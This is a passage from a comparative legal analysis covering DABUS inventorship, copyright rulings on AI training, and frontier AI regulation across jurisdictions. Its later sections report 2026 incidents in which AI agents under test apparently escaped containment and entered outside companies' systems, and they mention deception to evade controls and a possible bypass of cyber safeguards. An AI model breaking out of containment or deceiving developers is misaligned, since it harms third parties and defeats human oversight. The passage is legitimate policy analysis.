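Comparative lawyers expected something like this pattern long before DABUS. In *An Introduction to Comparative Law*, Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz presumed that legal systems tend to solve the same practical problem in much the same way, however different their concepts and history. They advised researchers who find great differences to check whether they had asked the right question. DABUS seems to be a good example on the main request. American judges relied on the meaning of a word and German judges on a legal relationship, but both refused to accept the machine as an inventor.

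Michaels groups the criticisms of this presumption into three. The first is that scientists should try to disprove a hypothesis, whereas Zweigert tells researchers to recheck their work only when the results contradict the presumption. The second is that the presumption favors similarity over difference, when researchers should be neutral. The third is that researchers who follow it find similarity by leaving out the cultural and legal details that made the systems different.

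The first criticism applies strongly to the DABUS record. Commentators have looked hard for reasons to discount South Africa's patent, such as the lack of substantive examination, but few have looked as hard at whether the refusals were also mechanical. An official who rejects a form because it names a machine as the inventor may have thought no more about invention than one who accepts it.

Michaels defends a narrower version of the presumption. In his view, two legal institutions can serve the same function while differing in everything else, so a finding of similarity holds only for the function the researcher chose to examine. Tort law and insurance, for example, can both compensate accident victims but have different side effects. Patent systems likewise look nearly identical if we ask whether a machine can be the inventor, but Germany and the EPO look quite different if we ask what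 Thaler must write to be named as the inventor himself.

The presumption should also work better in some fields than in others. Michaels notes that some comparative lawyers restrict it to societies at similar stages of development and to areas of law relatively free of value judgments. He objects that this nearly assumes the conclusion, since it excludes the problems that are not universal. Patent formalities are among the most technical areas of law, so agreement there is fairly weak evidence for the presumption.

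### Consensus or shallow agreement

Lawyers who advise companies tend to describe the results as a consensus. Brooks Kushman lists 15 jurisdictions that exclude AI inventors and finds that no examining patent system in its survey has substantively recognized one. The firm acknowledges that the courts reached their results in different ways and that the New Zealand statute was broad enough to make Thaler's argument possible. These differences hardly matter to a client who needs to know whether to name an AI as the inventor on a patent application.

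Blaszczyk goes further and argues that the courts were right. He says artificial inventors conflict with patent doctrine and with the bargain between inventor and society that justifies patents. He writes that the UK Supreme Court aligned itself with scholarship and with decisions abroad. But he also describes the judgment as a narrow reading of the British statute, so "aligned" is better evidence that the court agreed with others than that it followed them.

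In *The Thaler Decision in India and the Crisis of Anthropocentric Patent Theory*, Borthakur (2026) considers the agreement among courts shallow. She finds the Indian refusal defensible under the Patents Act but warns against mistaking convergence for "conceptual resolution". She argues that courts have kept to narrow questions of statutory interpretation and so have largely avoided asking whether patent law should recognize AI-generated inventions.

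She is right about the American court, which said that it did not need to "ponder these metaphysical matters". The criticism is less fair to Japan's Intellectual Property High Court, which discussed how patents on machine-made inventions might let machine owners monopolize ideas, or to the Full Court in Australia, which listed the policy choices legislators would face. Those judges saw the larger question but thought legislators should decide it. Their restraint is compatible with a firm consensus on what present statutes mean, and it leaves each legislature free to decide differently.

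## A comparison with rulings on training AI on copyrighted works

Little money depended on Thaler's applications, and no legislature had yet told judges how to treat a machine inventor. Lawsuits over AI training are a harder test of whether courts agree, because the sums are large, the statutes differ, and some legislatures had made rules before the cases began.

Verfassungsblog (2025) separates three points at which a developer might copy a protected work. Training usually requires copying works into a dataset. The finished model may contain a copy if it has memorized a work, meaning it can reproduce the work closely. The output may also repeat the work. The disputes below mostly concern training and the model, and are separate from the question of who, if anyone, is the author of the output.

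### Fair use in the United States

American law has no specific exception for AI training, so developers rely on fair use, a general defense to copyright infringement. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. A "transformative" use, one with a new purpose or character, is more likely to be fair.

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training ruled against the developer. Ross Intelligence was a startup trying to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for Ross, each pairing a legal question with passages from judicial opinions, and Ross used them to train a search engine. The memo writers took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, the short statements of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors add to each opinion.

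The US District Court for the District of Delaware ruled for Thomson Reuters in February 2025, after the judge revised parts of his 2023 opinion. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, he decided the fair use factors of purpose and market for Thomson Reuters and the other two for Ross. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld his ruling, which covered 2,243 headnotes, on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", because Ross had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and meant to compete directly with Thomson Reuters.

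Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Ross's system returned passages from existing opinions rather than generating new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this, but that copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in other AI cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, takes the broader view in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court should have given more weight to merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The ruling probably matters most to developers whose products replace the works they trained on, as Ross hoped to replace Westlaw.

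Two trial judges in San Francisco ruled for developers of generative models in June 2025, two days apart. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books used to train Claude. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Judge Alsup held that training was fair use because it was highly transformative, and that scanning purchased books was also fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

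Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the court's approval to July 2026 and describes the sum as a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. That description is misleading, because the plaintiffs had lost on training and their remaining claim concerned the pirated library.

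In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the Llama models. Judge Chhabria also found fair use, but largely because the plaintiffs presented so little evidence of market harm. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model can flood the market with competing books. Judge Alsup had rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival authors. Judge Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison. The two judges, in the same court, applied the same statute to similar facts, but they agreed more on the outcome than on the reasoning.

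American judges also disagree about lost license fees. The trial judge in *Ross* counted harm to a potential market for AI training data. Both San Francisco judges refused to count it, because an owner has no right to be paid for fair use. Mills reports that the Third Circuit ruled out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court summarized its own holding more narrowly, mentioning only the similar purpose and the direct competition.

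### Exceptions for data analysis

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, adopted before chatbots became common, lets anyone copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Copyright owners can opt out, but for works online they must do so in machine-readable form. Whether the exception covers the training of generative models is disputed.

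The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle that dispute in *Like Company v. Google*, but it may not. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, claims that Google trained its Gemini models on articles from the publisher's websites and reproduced the articles in the chatbot's answers. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), two of the Hungarian court's four questions concern training and the other two concern the answers.

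Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court on 3 November 2026 to reject the training questions as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained its models on these articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He also considered that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only use the publisher's right covers. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had already called the link between the training question and the facts "spurious at best".

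Szpunar still gave a view on training, but warned that some of it was provisional. He concluded that training involves reproducing works. He also found that the "three-step test" in international copyright treaties did not require a different reading of the mining exception. That test confines exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. *In Like Company v Google, Advocate General Szpunar argues that AI training* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by ChatGPT, summarizes him as placing training generally within the exception. His opinion does not bind the judges, who had not ruled when he delivered it. If they follow his advice, the EU will still have no binding answer on training.

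Japan's exception is broader. Since January 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let people copy works for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve enjoying what the works express. The exception covers commercial use and has no opt-out, but it does not allow copying that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Under 2024 government guidance, it does not protect a developer who trains a model in order to reproduce the creative expression of particular works. There is no known Japanese judgment applying Article 30-4 to a commercial generative model.

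Suppose a company trains a commercial model on a million news articles from open websites, and every publisher has posted a valid opt-out. Japanese law would probably allow this. EU law would not, at least for copying done in the EU, because the opt-outs remove its exception for text and data mining. Britain's exception for data analysis covers only non-commercial research, so the company would need a license there whether or not anyone had opted out. In the United States, the answer would depend on the four fair use factors, and perhaps on which judge weighed them. Most of these differences come from legislation, so courts could not remove them by following one another's judgments.

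### Does a trained model contain copies?

Courts in London and Munich gave what look like opposite answers to this question within a week of each other in November 2025.

Getty Images sued Stability AI in England over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. That left its claim about importing the finished model. British law forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy", which includes an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

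Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" could be intangible, like a computer file. But she held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and a model that has never stored a work is not one. The model's weights reflected patterns learned from the photographs. Getty argued that copying during training was enough to make the model an infringing copy, and did not try to show that the weights stored its photographs.

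In the German case, GEMA, a society that collects fees for composers and songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT had returned much of the lyrics word for word in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics were too long and the matches too close for coincidence, so the models must have memorized them. EU law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", and the court held that this includes text spread across a model's numerical parameters. It also held that the text and data mining exception allows copies made for analysis, but not lyrics that stay in the model afterwards.

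In July 2026 the same court ruled against Suno, an American company whose AI generates music, over six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) explains that the judges compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording. Both formats discard some of the original data but keep a recognizable copy. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

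| | England: *Getty v. Stability AI* | Munich: *GEMA v. OpenAI* and *GEMA v. Suno* |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Photographs | Lyrics of nine songs; six musical works |
| Evidence of memorization | None that Getty relied on to show storage | Outputs that closely matched the works |
| Legal question | Is the model an "infringing copy"? | Does the model reproduce the works? |
| Answer | No | Yes, for these works |
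| Status in December 2026 | Appeal heard in November; no judgment found | No appeal ruling found in either case |

The *Suno* court and the English court could both be right about the works before them, because the claimants proved different things. A model does not memorize everything it trains on. It may retain a lyric that appeared on thousands of web pages but nothing recognizable of a photograph it processed once. The Freelance therefore overstates the conflict when it writes that the *Suno* ruling "directly contradicted" the English one.

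Statutory wording explains less of the difference. The English judge read "infringing copy" as requiring a copy, so her question was close to the one the Munich judges asked, even though the phrase sounds narrower than reproduction in any form. British law also treats storing a work electronically as copying it.

Some of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as a copy. The Munich judges inferred from the output that the work was in the model. Justice Smith described the weights as the product of learning, and an English judge who adopted that description might say that a model can regenerate a lyric without containing it. The comparison with a JPEG answers that argument well for a memorized work, since a JPEG also consists only of numbers and is plainly a copy. The comparison fits the model as a whole less well, because nobody can recover most of the training data from the model.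 An English court would have to decide what counts as a copy if a claimant brought evidence like GEMA's.

The appeal in *Getty* may clarify what an infringing copy is. But Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* is right that the appeal will leave gaps. Getty abandoned its training claim, so the court will not decide whether training in Britain needs permission.

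### German judges apply American law

The *Suno* case also came close to testing how one rule works in two legal systems. Because Suno had trained its AI in the United States, the Munich court applied American law to that part of the claim and spent some thirty pages on fair use, according to The Freelance. It found that the training infringed copyright and that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around download restrictions.

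A German court and two Californian judges thus applied the same statute to AI training and reached opposite results. Differences in the facts, rather than in how Germans understand fair use, may explain this. Suno's model competes with the music it was trained on and had produced close imitations of the six songs, while the plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not claim that Claude had given users copies of their books. The Third Circuit also rejected fair use when the product competed with its source. Suno obtained the songs in a way that resembles Anthropic's downloads more than its purchases, although Judge Alsup treated the pirated library and the training as separate uses.

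### Four differences from the inventorship cases

The table compares the training disputes with Thaler's attempt to name DABUS as an inventor.

| Feature | Machine inventorship | Training on copyrighted works |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Same inventions and nearly the same request | Different works, models, sources and evidence |
| Statutes | Different words, but the right usually starts with the inventor | A flexible defense in the United States; exceptions of different breadth elsewhere |
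| Money at stake | Little, as far as anyone knows | Up to $1.5 billion in one settlement |
| Earlier legislation | None that decided whether machines can invent | Exceptions in the EU, Japan and Britain; none specific to AI in the United States |

Differences in the facts seem to explain much of the disagreement among the training rulings. The American cases show this best because the courts applied the same statute, yet Ross lost while Anthropic and Meta won on training. To decide fair use, judges have to look closely at what the developer copied and what the product does, whereas most courts in the DABUS cases could refuse the application after reading one entry on a form.

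Differences between statutes matter too, as the news articles example shows. Legislatures had already created some of these differences. New statutes can bring countries' laws closer together if legislators copy one another, but the EU and Japan chose different rules on opting out, and their courts have to apply them. The treaties did not prevent this, although they cover copyright exceptions in more detail than inventorship. The three-step test is loose enough that countries with different rules can each claim to satisfy it.

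The effect of money is harder to isolate. When the stakes are high, parties can spend more on expert evidence and appeals, which can reveal differences that a cheaper case would not. High stakes can also lead parties to settle before a court rules, as Anthropic did before an appeal court could review Judge Alsup's decision. Money may also explain some of the legislation, because industries lobby for exceptions they expect to need. So the last two rows of the table are probably not independent of each other.

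Legal systems can disagree even when large sums are not at stake. Germany and the EPO split over whether Thaler could be named as the person who caused DABUS to generate the invention, though no more money depended on that question than on whether the machine could be the inventor. Whether a machine can be an inventor is a yes-or-no question, while which human did enough is a matter of degree, like how much harm to a market makes copying unfair. This difference in the kind of question is a fifth difference between the two sets of cases, and it may matter as much as the four in the table.

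The contrast suggests that courts agree most readily when they receive the same facts, their laws share a starting point, and the question does not require them to measure anything. Two sets of cases cannot prove this. They differ in all four features, so any one of those features, or the kind of question, could explain the different results.

The comparison is also uneven because most of the training rulings so far come from trial courts, and appeals could bring them closer together. The inventorship cases also looked divided in August 2021, a month after Justice Beach's ruling and soon after South Africa granted its patent.

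A better test would change one feature at a time. GEMA could bring its claim about the same nine songs and the same OpenAI models in London, which would change the statute but keep the facts and the money at stake roughly the same. In countries that have already refused DABUS, a patent applicant could name a machine as the inventor of a drug worth billions. If the courts still refused, the small value of Thaler's inventions would look much less important.

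## Rules for frontier AI in the main jurisdictions

Legislatures, agencies and heads of government write the rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Judges have had little part in making these rules so far. Unlike a judge interpreting the word "inventor", rule-makers can set a threshold, a deadline or a fine as they like and change it later.

The main jurisdictions regulate frontier AI with different legal instruments. The EU has a single long statute, which the European Commission enforces. The US federal government has relied on an executive order and export controls, while some American states have passed their own laws. South Korea and Japan have framework statutes that leave much to ministries. In China, the internet regulator issues most of the rules.

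### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. They must all keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Having more than 10,000 registered business users is only one factor the Commission weighs when it designates a model, though Mills (2026) describes it as an alternative trigger in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*.

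Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but a voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for some other harms. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

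The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to models, order a provider to restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. Late that month it sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers, asking about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. Its resources are modest, with 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff working on AI safety, according to an Agence Europe headline from earlier in the year.

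### The US federal government

Congress has passed no frontier AI statute. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorizes mandatory licensing.

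Ten days later the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a release anyway, by ordering Anthropic to suspend access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Hoefer (2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably screen its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model, only to the chips that train one.

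The reason for the order is disputed. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards. The Council on Foreign Relations reports two other theories: that Anthropic had shared a model with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission, or that the order was part of a wider quarrel between Anthropic and the administration. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who said the government had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Tech Policy Press reported that the department later lifted the license requirement for named organizations. The department had reversed the ban by the start of July.

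At the government's request, OpenAI limited its next release, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, and launched it broadly only after the administration agreed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is openly hostile to the president, but the sequence of events supports its argument fairly well. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best product for more than two weeks has a strong reason to cooperate. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

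The framework itself is still secret. Citing people who knew its contents, Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that it covers only closed American models with leading hacking abilities and leaves out American models anyone can download. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that rules of this kind rest on broad executive discretion and avoid ordinary rulemaking. They are also easy to reverse, because a later president could withdraw the order in a day.

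### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and release a transparency report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

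New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definitions but has a shorter reporting deadline and higher fines for repeat violations. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, in May 2026. According to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese analysis of rules for unreleased models, the Illinois bill refers to development as well as deployment and relies on yearly outside audits.

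These state laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to discourage state AI regulation and seek a federal law that would override it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Pillsbury adds that the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and that members of both parties have circulated a draft bill that would temporarily suspend some state laws.

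### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. A decree applies the Act's safety duties to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and also meet criteria for how advanced and risky they are. The operator must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised to impose none for at least the first year.

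Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no threshold and no fines. Businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful cases and give advice. Officials can put pressure on a company by publishing what they find, but the Act gives them no power to block a model.

China's rules depend on who can use a service rather than on the computing power behind it. Under measures from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence public opinion. More than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, who rate China's pre-release review as "enforced" and the European and American reviews as still phasing in. They rightly conclude that Americans are wrong to think China leaves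 AI unregulated. But the Chinese review largely checks content, so it is a poor match for European tests of whether a model might help with an attack or escape control.

On 16 October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access through websites or apps, and exempts technology already public. By contrast, the Commerce Department's June order applied to foreigners' access to a commercial service.

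### The rules side by side

In the table below, W marks cells whose wording largely matches another row's, and A marks cells that share only an aim with other rows. Unmarked cells have no real counterpart.

| Jurisdiction | Models covered | Duties before release | Incident reporting | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act) | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP (A) | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it, document it (A) | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code (A) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (A) |
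| California (SB 53) | Above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million revenue (W) | Publish a safety framework and a transparency report (W) | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (W for what counts, A for the deadline) | $1 million per violation (A) |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | As in California (W) | As in California (W) | 72 hours (W for what counts, A for the deadline) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations (A) |
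| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus further criteria (A) | Assess and reduce risks, report results to the ministry (A) | Must have a system for handling incidents; no fixed deadline (A) | 30 million won (A) |
| US federal (June 2026 order) | Set by a classified test of cyber abilities (A) | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days (A) | None | None in the order |
| Japan (AI Promotion Act) | No special category | Cooperate with government policy | None | None |
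| China (2023 measures and cybersecurity rules) | Generative AI offered to the public; no computing threshold | Security assessment and filing for services that could influence opinion (A) | Serious network incidents, usually within 4 hours; not specific to AI (A) | Suspension, and fines under other laws (A) |

Only California's and New York's rules share wording, because New York's legislators deliberately copied California's text. Rules in different countries share at most a purpose. South Korea's come closest to the two states' rules, with the same training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but the tests that accompany the threshold differ.

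The difference between 10^25 and 10^26 matters in practice. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens would therefore need

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The model's developer would have the full set of duties in the EU and none under the frontier laws of California, New York or South Korea. Later training could bring the model under California's law, which counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. Whether the US framework covered the model would depend on a test that is not public.

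The penalties differ by much more. For a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine would be €600 million, tens of thousands of times the Korean maximum. A global developer could rationally treat the Korean fine as a minor expense, though it might still obey the law to stay on good terms with the ministry.

Governments have at least moved in the same direction on incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU required it for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California joined them within months, and New York followed. But after discovering an incident, a company could have three days to report it in New York and 15 days in California.

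### One set of incidents, three authorities

In 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered the computer systems of outside companies. Several authorities have had to respond to the same events, which makes them the closest parallel in frontier AI to the DABUS applications for comparing legal systems. But each authority has chosen which question to address, whereas Thaler put the same question to every patent office.

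| Authority | Companies | Legal basis | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of California | OpenAI | Claim that the harm was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards | Lawsuit filed on 16 November |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices | Demands for documents and testimony |
| European Commission | OpenAI and Anthropic | The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk | Assessing replies; formal investigations may follow |

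*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a case about fault. SB 53 would be an awkward basis for that case because most of the law's "critical safety incidents" involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that injured nobody might not qualify as a critical safety incident, even though legislators wrote SB 53 with frontier models in mind.

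The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices without showing that a model is dangerous in general. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. It is deceptive if it misleads consumers. The agency could compare what the companies promised about safety with what they did. It might be harder to link a break-in at another company to an injury to consumers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) dates the FTC's demands for documents to 14 October. It also lists a nonprofit's lawsuit against OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the lawsuit meritless.

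In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has said publicly only that it is assessing the replies, and it has reached no finding against either company.

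It is uncertain whether the incidents had to be reported in Europe. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable but that similar ones in future might not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about that incident. Soares says the company did not report an earlier one in May, although the Act required it to.

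### The AI Act's research exemption

The European case may fail regardless of how careful the companies were, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The agents were being tested. According to Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, OpenAI reported that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident.

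Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks its drafters did not foresee agents escaping during tests, and that it would be a stretch to say such an agent had been put into service. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, says the Act is product legislation, so its duties depend on events such as a sale or a launch.

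An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny, which summarizes the Euronews report, adds that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a better argument for a new rule than for this reading of the Act, because laboratory safety laws apply before anything escapes and the Act's exemption has no exception for accidents.

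It has one exception, for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A company that meant to keep its agent inside a simulation was not running such a trial.

The Commission has a better argument, based on the duties attached to models already on sale. It told Soares that providers must manage systemic risk "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. On this view, OpenAI and Anthropic were already bound because they sell advanced models in Europe, and poor containment could show that they had assessed their risks badly. This argument works for a marketed model or an earlier stage of one, but it is harder to apply to a research model that the company never meant to sell.

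Andrš argues that even such a model may fall under the Act if the company uses it internally. An explanatory passage in the Act gives her some support, because it excuses purely internal use only if that use is not essential for serving customers and does not affect people's rights. A model that helps build or test commercial products might not meet those conditions. But the passage is not binding on its own, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release.

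Scannell has the stronger case on the wording alone for a purely experimental model, but the Commission's position is much stronger if that model, or one built from it, was already available in Europe. A court may have to decide, and it would need to know exactly which models took part.

California's lawsuit and the FTC's inquiry do not depend on a launch date in the same way, because general duties of care and consumer law apply to conduct. The most detailed frontier AI law of the three may therefore be the hardest to apply to these incidents.

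### The Brussels Effect

Companies and governments outside the EU sometimes follow its rules without being required to. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels Effect. Her 2020 book of that name gives five conditions for it: a large market, the capacity to regulate, strict rules, customers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that is costly to make in separate versions. A company may then apply the EU's rules everywhere (the *de facto* effect), and foreign legislatures may copy them (the *de jure* effect).

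Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They expected parts of the law to have both *de facto* and *de jure* Brussels effects, and thought the *de facto* effect was especially likely for large American companies with systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

Frontier models meet some of Bradford's conditions well. The EU is a large market, and its rules have the lowest computing threshold and the highest fines in the table. Training is also hard to divide by market. A developer will not train separate models for Europe and the United States, so any safety work it does during training for the EU benefits users everywhere. Release is easier to divide, because a company can delay a launch in Europe or leave out a feature there. The weakest condition is the EU's capacity to regulate, because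 it has only about 40 people to oversee the safety of models from more than 30 providers.

Some evidence supports a *de facto* effect. The two American companies signed the EU's code, and OpenAI reported an incident from its own internal tests to a European regulator. But leading developers had begun to write safety frameworks before the Act's duties applied, and sixteen companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish theirs. The EU's and California's rules may be alike because both turned existing company practice into law.

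The evidence of *de jure* convergence is mixed. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) observes that laws in South Korea and Vietnam, and proposals in Canada and Brazil, treat AI as a product and regulate its safety by degree of risk, like the EU. But South Korea did not adopt the EU's threshold or anything like its fines, and New York copied California rather than the EU. Governments seem more willing to borrow the EU's categories than its thresholds and fines.

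### Technical standards

Standards could make the rules more alike in practice without changing the statutes. If two laws require a developer to test for dangerous abilities and accept the same test, the developer can test once for both. California already requires large developers to explain how their frameworks take account of national and international standards. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within organizations, has existed since 2023.

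The European Commission said in draft guidance on incident reporting that it wanted to align with the common reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. But that guidance covers high-risk systems such as hiring tools, and general-purpose models have a separate template. European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for AI Act standards, which is one reason providers of frontier models rely on the code of practice instead.

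The American framework is an obstacle to a common standard because the most important national test of cyber risk is a classified benchmark. Other countries can adopt the methods that companies publish for EU or Californian purposes, but they cannot adopt this benchmark unless Washington shares it. There may be good reasons for secrecy, since a public test of hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train a model to pass.

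### Treaties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed. The treaty binds only those that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members.

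Even full ratification would change little in the table. China is not a party to the convention, which has no computing threshold, reporting deadline or fine. The convention requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, but each may choose how to deal with private companies, and none has to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security.

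Like the AI Act, the convention exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, but it removes the exemption if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If the AI Act had a similar exception for tests that could harm outsiders, the Commission would have a much easier case over the 2026 incidents.

Governments have not moved toward a treaty on those incidents. In September, after several AI leaders called for slower development, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would bring leading AI companies together to discuss it. That meeting would be with companies rather than governments, and a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

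### National security and industrial rivalry

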